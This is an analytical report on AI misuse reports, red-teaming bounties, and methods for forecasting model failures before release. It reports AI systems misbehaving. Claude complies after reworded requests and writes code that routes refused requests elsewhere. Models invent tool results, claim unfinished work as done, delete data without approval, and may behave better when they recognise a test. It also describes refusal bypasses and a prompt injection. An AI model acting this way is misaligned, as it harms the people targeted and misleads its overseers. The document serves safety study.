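Some users overcome a refusal by giving a respectable reason for the request. In *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, Joyce, a vice-president at Google, describes an actor who got help from Google's Gemini model after an initial refusal by claiming to be taking part in a security contest. Google's November 2025 threat report describes others who posed as students. Such requests are hard to block because the reasons given are often true. The students in the defence contest that Scale Labs studied needed the same kinds of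 help, and models sometimes refused them.

False identities play a smaller part in Anthropic's cases. One Chinese state security bureau openly told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The Moscow procurement manager disguised who wanted the goods to deceive suppliers, not the model.

Actors more often asked again in different words. Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a Chinese security operation, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control. The operators of a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the propagandist gave the weighting a neutral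 name and kept the scores.

Prompt-level tests can cover this route more easily than any other in these reports, as long as the tester continues after the first refusal. Most of the researchers whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed stopped at that point.

### Other people's accounts

The French-speaking hacktivist wrote a program that searched publicly shared software for AI service keys that their owners had exposed by accident. The program switched between the working keys, so the hacktivist's requests were mixed in with the owners'. The campaign ran for a month on these keys alone. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic counted as targets, including political parties and media outlets, and then built a search engine that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement.

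A red team could have tested whether Claude would help with the break-ins, but prompting it would not have revealed that customers were leaving their keys in public. Stolen keys also weaken Wang and colleagues' argument for limiting a tester's tries, because an attacker with a supply of keys can continue after a ban. The biology platform was running again within days of losing its accounts, and the operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

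Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for September 2026 describes intruders who obtain AI services at a victim's expense. According to SecurityBrief, one intruder used an exposed access token to get into an organisation's cloud account, switched on AI services there and requested more graphics processors to run them. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* adds that market prices for stolen credentials more than doubled in 2026. That suggests strong demand, but it doesn't show how often buyers use the access for attacks, since some may just want a cheaper subscription.

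#### A prompt injection by criminals

One group stole keys by attacking an AI system directly. Its Russian-speaking members had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies. They planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations, which exposed the vendor's keys for several AI services. The group then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

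Security researchers had been demonstrating attacks of this kind for years, and in this case criminals used one for profit. The case therefore supports testing for prompt injection, even though the web searches found that most injections on public pages are pranks or defences against scraping. It also supports testing internal systems, since a company that tested only its public chatbot would have missed the weak point, an internal evaluation system that held valuable keys.

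A few months earlier, in February, Google (2026) said it had seen no direct attacks on leading models or AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled and usually state-backed hackers. It had seen frequent attempts by private companies to extract its models' abilities. This does not conflict with the later report, because the group that attacked the AI vendor was after money.

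#### Attackers who test like a red team

Companies that want to copy a model may search for weaknesses more systematically than most criminals do. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic forbids this without permission and tries to stop outsiders from reading Claude's full reasoning, which is especially useful for training. It says that one unauthorised laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a much larger campaign.

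The laboratory searched broadly and then repeated whatever succeeded, as automated red teams such as AutoPI do. This shows that some real attackers do more than guess. The average success rate of the 12,000 techniques would have made the system look safe, although the laboratory needed only one that worked. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, so its account of their motives deserves some caution.

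### Moving to another model

Anthropic noticed the platform for biologists in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic found that the platform served dozens of researchers, some with links to military institutions, and that its developers had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The developers later added an automatic check that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code after the developers presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic doesn't say that the researchers intended harm.

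A refusal rate measured on one model doesn't show how much harm the refusals prevent, because that depends on where the user goes next. Sometimes the alternative is much less useful. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, which had fewer safeguards. Anthropic thinks these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The filter on the stronger models therefore seems to have achieved a good deal, even though the researcher could still use the weaker ones and the research continued.

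These cases only partly support researchers' common expectation that people will switch to open models, which anyone can download and run. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs on local models. Banning his account stopped the design work but left the platform running. A Chinese military researcher ran a private model alongside Claude. Anthropic doesn't report that a refusal caused either choice. Where refusals clearly caused a switch, the user often chose another commercial model. For example, employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu switched from Anthropic's Fable model to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

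It can also be hard to tell which model somebody used. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones, so its customers could benefit from a jailbreak without writing one. Anthropic found a reseller that advertised Claude but supplied something else. Anthropic also says that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. One of those customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance video of a single person and believed it was using Kimi.

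### Familiar attacks at higher speed

The most dramatic cases involve agents that carry out an attack with little supervision. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity* describes one from Google's September report. The attackers took over part of an organisation's cloud system and used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours. CyberInsider reports that they wanted money and combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of instructions prepared in advance. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of agents that work autonomously.

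The hacking cases Anthropic reports are similar. One intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud system in about three hours. Much of the software for running such agents is now publicly available, so attackers needn't build it themselves. Even so, Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing.

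The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly concluded in November 2026 that the attacks it had seen were faster and cheaper than before, but not novel.

"Not novel" refers to the type of attack. The hacktivist exploited an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. A Chinese-speaking group used agents to search for flaws around the clock and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. The attacks that followed were still of a familiar type. Investigators may also recognise familiar attacks more readily than new ones, which could partly explain the finding.

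If the finding is broadly right, a test should measure whether a model can complete an ordinary attack from beginning to end, and how much time and skill it saves the attacker. Making the prompt harder or stranger would add little. Marchal and colleagues found in 2024 that most misuse needed little skill, and by 2026 some quite complicated operations needed little skill too. Exceptions include the people who used Claude for weapons software, who already had expertise in the hardware, though not necessarily any special skill in manipulating a model.

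### Undressing people with Grok

Around January 2026, people used the image-editing feature of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. They were ordinary users who made plain requests and didn't need a stolen key, a false identity or a project divided into pieces.

Such misuse was well known by then, so a developer could have put this request on a test plan without predicting anything new. Nonconsensual sexual images already appear 24 times in the tally by Marchal and colleagues. Some came from paid "undressing" services that mostly targeted celebrities, and others from pupils who bullied classmates.

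The test would also have been simple. A tester could upload a photograph of a clothed adult who had agreed to take part, ask for the edit in everyday words and look at the result. The misuse alone can't show whether xAI skipped such a test or ran it and released the feature anyway. A better red team could correct only the first failure.

The case also shows why the difficulty of an attack is a bad guide to its importance. A one-line request that anyone could think of would score poorly in a contest that rewards ingenuity, but a great many people could make it. The victim here is neither the user nor the system's owner, so a threat model that covers only those two would leave her out.

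### What the reports leave out

These reports can't be used to estimate how common an attack is. If five of twenty published cases involved stolen or resold access, that would not mean a quarter of abusers get access that way, because the provider chose which cases to publish. Providers also prefer notable and novel cases, which favours unusual methods. Even Anthropic's larger study of banned accounts covers only those that its safeguards and investigators found.

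The September report comes closest to giving a rate when it describes a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts and says that most were ordinary civilian science, but it doesn't say how many of the 35 worried it. By contrast, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told ITPro that one can assume "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If so, we can infer almost nothing about how an attacker used AI from the fact that they used it.

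Undetected abuse is even harder to estimate. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its report through outside tips, one from OpenAI and the other from an investigative group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner. Anthropic's own monitoring had not yet found either operation, though it might have done so later.

Two independent lists of cases would allow a rough estimate of the total. If a provider finds A operations, outside investigators find B, and C appear on both lists, the total is about

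A × B / C

Suppose a provider finds 40 operations and outsiders find 10, with 4 on both lists. The provider has found 40 percent of the outsiders' cases. If it has found the same share of all operations, there are about 100, and 54 are on neither list. But providers don't publish the overlap, and the two searches aren't really independent, because both are more likely to find large or careless operations. This estimate would therefore probably be too low.

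Journalists usually see the finished product and its victims, while a provider sees the requests behind it. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the material leaves its platform. A tester needs both press and provider reports to connect a type of prompt with the harm it causes.

The absence of reported misuse doesn't prove much either. Apart from one instance of distillation, Anthropic reports no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but people who misused those models may also have been better at avoiding detection. Anthropic had also made Mythos less widely available, so fewer people could try to misuse it.

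Finally, providers leave out some details on purpose. Anthropic withheld the institutions, countries and some of the techniques in its biology cases, partly to protect the scientists. This is sensible, but an outside red team can learn from the report that somebody got past a regional block or a filter without learning enough to check whether the same method would work again.

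## Forecasting failures by replaying real traffic

Misuse reports appear after the harm and give no rates. A company that keeps its users' conversations can try to estimate rates before it releases a model by giving it conversations people have already had with an older one. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

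### One conversation, replayed

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 about a rash and then asked which cream to buy. The researchers draw this conversation at random from recent traffic and delete everything after the question about the cream. The unreleased model, GPT-5.4, then writes its own answer.

After many such replays, an automated audit searches the new replies for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any it finds to their list. A language model with fixed instructions then grades the replies for each kind on the list. The share of bad replies is the forecast for that kind, and the researchers don't change it afterwards. Once GPT-5.4 is in use, they run the same grader on real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecasts.

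Eleven of the 20 items on the list for GPT-5.4 were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine concerned the model's own conduct, such as inventing search results or claiming to have finished work it had not done.

### Which failures will become more common?

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used in its safety reports. These prompts also come from real conversations, but OpenAI chose them because they had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covers nine kinds of harmful content across three model changes, or 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 percent) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54 percent).

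Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concern extremist content. No model failed any of the prompts on that subject, so the prediction was no change, which counted as wrong. Without these three cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The replay still did better, but ten cases is a small sample. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed less, the replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, about as often as guessing would be.

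The replay also predicts the rate of bad replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across 60 forecasts for three models. If the true rate is 10 bad replies in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. A set of prompts chosen for their difficulty can't give this rate directly.

The audit would also have caught *calculator hacking*, the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in these releases. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Nobody had planned to test for this. However, this is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers found it in the replay only in retrospect.

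### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest forecast is that the rate of bad replies will be the same as last time. For GPT-5.4, the replay came closer to the actual rate than this forecast did on 11 of the 20 items, and on average it was no better. In Williams and colleagues' preregistered test, p was 0.66, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay about two times in three. The table shows some of the forecasts, in bad replies per 100,000.

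| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts its reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of invented tool results tripled, and the replay predicted nearly all of the rise. For the last three rows, OpenAI would have made better predictions by assuming no change. The forecast for calculator hacking suggested that the problem was almost solved, but the rate then tripled, to about 21 times the predicted level.

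Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many respects, which made the previous model's rate a hard forecast to beat. Replay was more accurate on 8 of the 11 items whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on 3 of the other 9. The explanation is reasonable but doesn't help a developer much, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. The 92 percent figure has the same limitation, because it describes cases selected by their outcome.

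The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also not made entirely in advance. OpenAI registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced it on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. The team did not look at the real rates until the next day, so the revised forecasts were still blind. The researchers later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the replay look worse. The replay still predicted rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did (closer on 6 of 9 items, p = 0.047), but this finding comes from an analysis the researchers changed after seeing the results, and they don't treat it as confirmed.

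The study also left out a good deal of traffic, so its forecasts don't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's API, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, or users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

### Old prompts or a poor imitation?

A replay can be wrong for two reasons. People may talk to the new model about different things, or the simulation may not run the model as the real product does, for example because a web search returns something else. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, after its release. Write r(old) for the rate when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations, r(own) for the rate when it replays its own, and R for the real rate. Then

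r(old) / R = [r(old) / r(own)] × [r(own) / R]

The first factor on the right compares old conversations with new ones, with everything else held fixed. The second compares the simulation with the product on the same kind of conversation. The factors are multiplied, so they can cancel. If using old conversations doubles the rate and a faulty simulation halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

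The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect one, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software ran the model differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. That is encouraging for OpenAI, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask next year. The error from relying on old conversations was small, but all the models in the study were chatbots that people used in much the same way, so it may be larger for a model that can do something new.

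OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) deals with the problem by comparing two simulations. OpenAI replays the same traffic with GPT-5.5 and with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so a fault that affects both models equally cancels out. It predicts 40 percent more disallowed sexual content with Sol (from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies) and about 40 percent fewer bad replies on mental health. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since then. Improving the method with every release makes it harder to check earlier forecasts.

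### The same method with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public log of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had three of the GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of its conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior in those replies with the real rates. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

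Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The average error was roughly threefold, and 95 percent of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Because the rates span four orders of magnitude, the predictions are useful for telling common failures from rare ones, but they are too coarse to show whether a problem has doubled. Replaying WildChat conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although nobody in 2023 could have had that failure in mind.

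The errors were about 37 times larger on six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or promising to continue work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across all eight kinds, including these six. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless a few extreme errors account for most of the first. Either way, WildChat is a poor source for this purpose, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two messages from the user, and 3 percent consist of a greeting.

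An outside auditor also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader decide whether the model misled the user on purpose. Without that reasoning, the average error on misconduct rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but errors on concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Because anyone can use WildChat, it allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four laboratories answer 10,000 of its prompts and asked an OpenAI model to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations designed to bring out serious misconduct. The two tests ranked these models almost identically. Ordinary prompts may reveal the same weaknesses as invented stress tests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may instead mostly reflect common faults such as making things up,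 but they can't tell which explanation is right. If it is the second, a good score on such a stress test is weak evidence that a model will avoid rare and serious failures.

### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and the effect this may have on its behaviour. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a red team's success rate will be lower than it would be in real use. The rate can also be too high, if the model takes less care because it treats the test as a toy problem.

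Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they had a separate copy of the model judge whether complete conversations were tests. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of conversations from traditional tests as tests, and 5.4 percent of real ones. Second, they searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018 percent of real conversations and 1.2 to 26.8 percent of alignment tests. Third, they searched for any reasoning about grading or monitoring, which appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations and up to 76 percent of test conversations.

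Replayed conversations were much closer to real ones on all three measures, and the separate copy labeled 5.1 percent of them as tests. Tests are easier to recognize because they contain obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. In a replay, a real person wrote every message for their own purposes, so the conversation contains almost no sign of a test before the new model starts writing. Some real conversations do look like tests, often because the user is trying out the model or doing homework.

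Attack prompts written for a red-team exercise probably share the weakness of other handwritten tests. Real jailbreaks, replayed with their surrounding conversations, should have less of it.

#### Coding agents are harder to fool

The advantage is smaller for agents, because an agent also opens files, runs programs and reads the results. The researchers can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems, so they have another language model simulate the tools' responses. In a trial with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, a judge saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. The rate rose to 49.5 percent, nearly the 50 percent expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that day, a store of past tool responses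 and read-only network services.

This kind of replay has had one apparent success. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously overstep its instructions, for example by deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 serious oversteps by Astra and 73 by Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions. A mixture of models produced the original sessions, so part of the gap may reflect Astra itself rather than a flaw in the simulation. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes one trigger that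 also occurs in real use: a tool returns an error, or a file has changed since the model last read it.

The AI publication Transformer raised the concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass its tests. OpenAI checked this in part by leaving out every task on which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, which is fairly good evidence that evaluation awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement. However, the check catches only awareness that appears in the written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there.

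### What a replay says about attackers

Deployment simulation is better suited than a contest or a list of jailbreaks to estimating how often a model will fail in use, but it counts all misbehaviour, whether or not anyone was attacking. Models invent facts without being jailbroken, and this was the most common problem in the GPT-5.4 traffic. Even the rate for hateful content combines plain requests with elaborate tricks. A low median error over 20 kinds of misbehaviour therefore doesn't show that the method predicts attacks well, and the study reports no separate forecast for attacks.

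There is also reason to expect replay to predict jailbreaks badly, because people devised the attacks in last month's conversations for last month's model. Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt and that a tenth of the attempts work, so 1 message in 100,000 gets a harmful reply. The developer then trains the new model to refuse every jailbreak in the logs, and a replay forecasts a rate of zero. After release, attackers reword their prompts until a tenth of them work again, and the real rate returns to 1 in 100,000. Shen and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 that a few typos can be enough to make a jailbreak work again after it has stopped working.

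Replaying a single reply adds to the problem. When the old model refused, the attacker wrote the next message in response to that refusal. If the new model had refused differently or not at all, the attacker would have written something else. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but their result was preliminary and covered misbehaviour in general, most of which doesn't depend on an opponent who adapts.

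The excluded traffic matters more for attacks than for ordinary failures. Many of the operations in Anthropic's misuse reports used stolen API keys or coding agents, and the ChatGPT study covers neither the API nor Codex. Someone planning a crime also has good reason to use a temporary chat or refuse to let OpenAI reuse the conversation. The replay of internal coding tasks doesn't fill this gap, because those tasks come from OpenAI's employees rather than from attackers.

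OpenAI calls the method a complement to red teaming, not a replacement, mainly because a replay can't measure anything that happens less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of a million. But it would happen about a hundred times a day on a service that handles a billion conversations daily.

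### Extrapolating to failures too rare to sample

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to forecast such failures from small samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the fact that a model's replies to the same prompt vary. A model that refuses a prompt once may give a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of producing the behaviour, even if every reply in the test was harmless. The researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many replies or from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

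Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. In practice this means that −ln Q shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in a hundred works 0.1 percent of the time, and the most dangerous in a thousand works 1 percent of the time.

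| Number of prompts | Probability for the worst prompt | −ln of that probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 6.91 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.61 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 3.07 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | 2.05 | Forecast |

The third column falls by a third at each step. The forecast is that one of 100,000 prompts will work about once in eight tries, but a developer who saw only the first thousand might conclude that no prompt works reliably.

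Trying many different prompts can also make a harmful answer likely, even if each one rarely works, just as repeating a single prompt can.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a small set of prompts to forecast the probability for the worst prompt in a large set, then checked the forecast against the large set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent did. The forecasts were too low, which is the worse error for a safety test, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

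A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but isn't quite a measure of useful help. A smaller test sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. Its forecasts were much closer, typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and they were right three times in four about whether at least one prompt would work more than half the time. The study's largest extrapolation was a thousandfold, much less than would be needed to go from a test to billions of real messages.

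The forecasts also assume that the prompts in use come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study attackers who adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal isn't choosing the next prompt at random, and can find a working prompt far sooner than the curve predicts. The forecast is more useful for estimating what many unskilled people will find by chance.

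Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming, by contrast, finds failures without estimating how probable they are.

Two newer methods are designed to find rare failures and estimate their probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes one prompt at a time and samples replies from a version of the model altered to be unsafe. It then divides each reply's weight by how many times more likely the unsafe version was to write it than the original. If 200 of 1,000 replies are harmful and each was 10,000 times more likely in the unsafe version, the estimate for the original model is 200 / 10,000 / 1,000, or 2 in 100,000. Measuring that rate by sampling the original model would take hundreds of thousands of replies.

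Eshra and colleagues instead search among prompts in stages. They start with random prompts, keep those with the worst results, generate variations whose results are at least as bad, and repeat. If they keep a tenth of the prompts at each of two stages and 30 percent of the final group crosses the failure threshold, the estimated probability that a random prompt causes a failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 percent. They needed as few as 200 trials per estimate on 12 models. But they tested only for replies that were far too long or repetitive, and their software assembled the prompts from word fragments. Nobody knows how often real users would type anything similar, so Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for comparing models, not for estimating how often failures will occur in use.

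## Feeding real attacks back into testing

Replaying old conversations cannot test a new model against attacks that people have not written yet. Developers try to find new attacks early by paying outsiders to break their systems, searching their own traffic for abuse, sharing records and setting up decoys. These methods vary widely in how many real attacks they find.

### Bounties and public challenges

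*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested a new safeguard with a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. The safeguard is a set of filters, called classifiers, that check what a user sends and what the model writes. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

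Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Their task was to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic wanted to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject, because someone building a weapon would need answers to many questions. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the method got the model to answer.

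The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (the 90 percent interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417) and sent in 113 reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. No report got all ten questions answered, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's answer to count.

The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which would make a product unusable. In the best reports, participants also mostly exploited the scoring. Some reworded a question so innocently that the answer was probably of little use, and others got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. Neither trick would help someone build a weapon. One report did expose a mistake that a test of the filters alone would have missed. The software kept sending users up to 128 tokens of an answer after a filter had flagged it.

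In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a later version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, but only in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless code words for dangerous chemicals. Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day and paid the four a total of $55,000, so money as well as time may explain the late successes.

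The questions and filters had changed since the first programme, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, if one group fails to break a system in several thousand hours, another may well succeed in about the same time.

Anthropic now runs a permanent bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which again asks for universal jailbreaks. The programmer Simon Willison criticised this goal in 2025 because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap. The first programme did pay for partial success, so his criticism applies more to how Anthropic reported the result. It still has some merit, because many of the people in Anthropic's misuse reports didn't need a universal jailbreak. The Iranian malware developer, for example, got help by asking for pieces that looked harmless.

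#### Do paid volunteers resemble attackers?

In some ways the volunteers had an easier job than a real attacker. Anthropic told the first group how the system worked and which of their answers had passed. In the public challenge, an automatic grader judged each answer, whereas a real weapon builder would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were right. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the challenge. It says that in real use it could investigate people who keep setting off the filters and then update the filters.

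In other ways the volunteers were weaker. Anthropic chose the first group partly for their ethical judgment, and they had no stolen accounts to hide their identities. They also had no reason to improve an answer once it contained half the detail, because that was enough to earn them the money.

Bounties are therefore good evidence that somebody can break a system, but poor evidence of which methods criminals prefer. For weapons, they may still be the best source, since a developer can't reasonably wait for a large sample of real attempts. For fraud or spam, a company's own traffic should be more informative.

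### From detected abuse to new tests

A company can't have its staff read millions of private conversations to find new attacks. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that uses AI models to read them instead. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, describes the steps. A model first describes each conversation, for instance by what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and removes groups with too few users or conversations (such as fewer than 50 conversations). Finally, another model gives the summary of each remaining group a privacy score from 1 to 5.

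This method doesn't need a list of known attacks. If thousands of people start making the same odd request, those requests may show up as a group even though nobody has built a detector for them. However, a new attack usually starts small, and the privacy rule removes small groups. Suppose an attack occurs in 200 of ten million conversations and the company analyses a random million. The sample will contain about 20 examples, which is below a threshold of 50. A lower threshold would catch more rare attacks but give users in small groups less protection.

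If the description records only what each user wanted, ten people who use the same trick for ten purposes may end up in ten different groups. To find the trick, the company would also need the model to describe how each user tried to get the answer.

#### One example, a thousand variants

Once a company has found an attack, it can use software to produce more like it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defence works when it is built from a single example of an attack. They took six published ways of jailbreaking a model and gave the defender one successful attack of each kind. A language model summarised the strategy behind each example and wrote up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then trained an input filter on the imitations and harmless messages.

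The filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same six kinds by 99.6 percent on average, and that of variants it had not been trained on by 93.6 percent. Much of the benefit came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the filter only on copies of the original examples, about 12 percent of all test attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3 percent when they used the full set of imitations. Filters that searched for fixed text patterns also worked well on the original kinds of attack but lost more of their effect on the variants.

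The variants were fairly similar to the originals. One used Morse code where the original had used another simple code, and nobody revised an attack after seeing the new filter block it. The 93.6 percent figure therefore probably overstates how well the filter would work against an attacker who keeps trying, like the one in *BrowseSafe++*.

Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. The method is best suited to harms that take many requests, because the developer then has time to respond, and it comes too late if one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

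#### Google's cycle for Workspace

Google applies the same idea to Workspace, its set of office programs. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central catalogue of attacks. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether it is already in the catalogue, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to a team. Software then generates variants of the attack. Google uses some of them to retrain its defences and keeps others for testing. If an attack is urgent, engineers can block it sooner with a simple rule.

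Google then simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without the new defence. This is a sound way to measure what the defence adds, but Gavish gives no success rates. The test may also be too easy. If variants of one attack are in both the training and test sets, a good score shows mainly that the defence has learned that attack.

The catalogue has four sources: Google's human red team, its automated red team, outside researchers who earn rewards, and attacks that others have made public. Abuse detected in Workspace itself isn't among them, although Google may well use it in other ways. Gavish also doesn't say how many of the catalogued attacks came from criminals. A company could run this cycle efficiently while training its defences mostly on researchers' work.

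### Shared records

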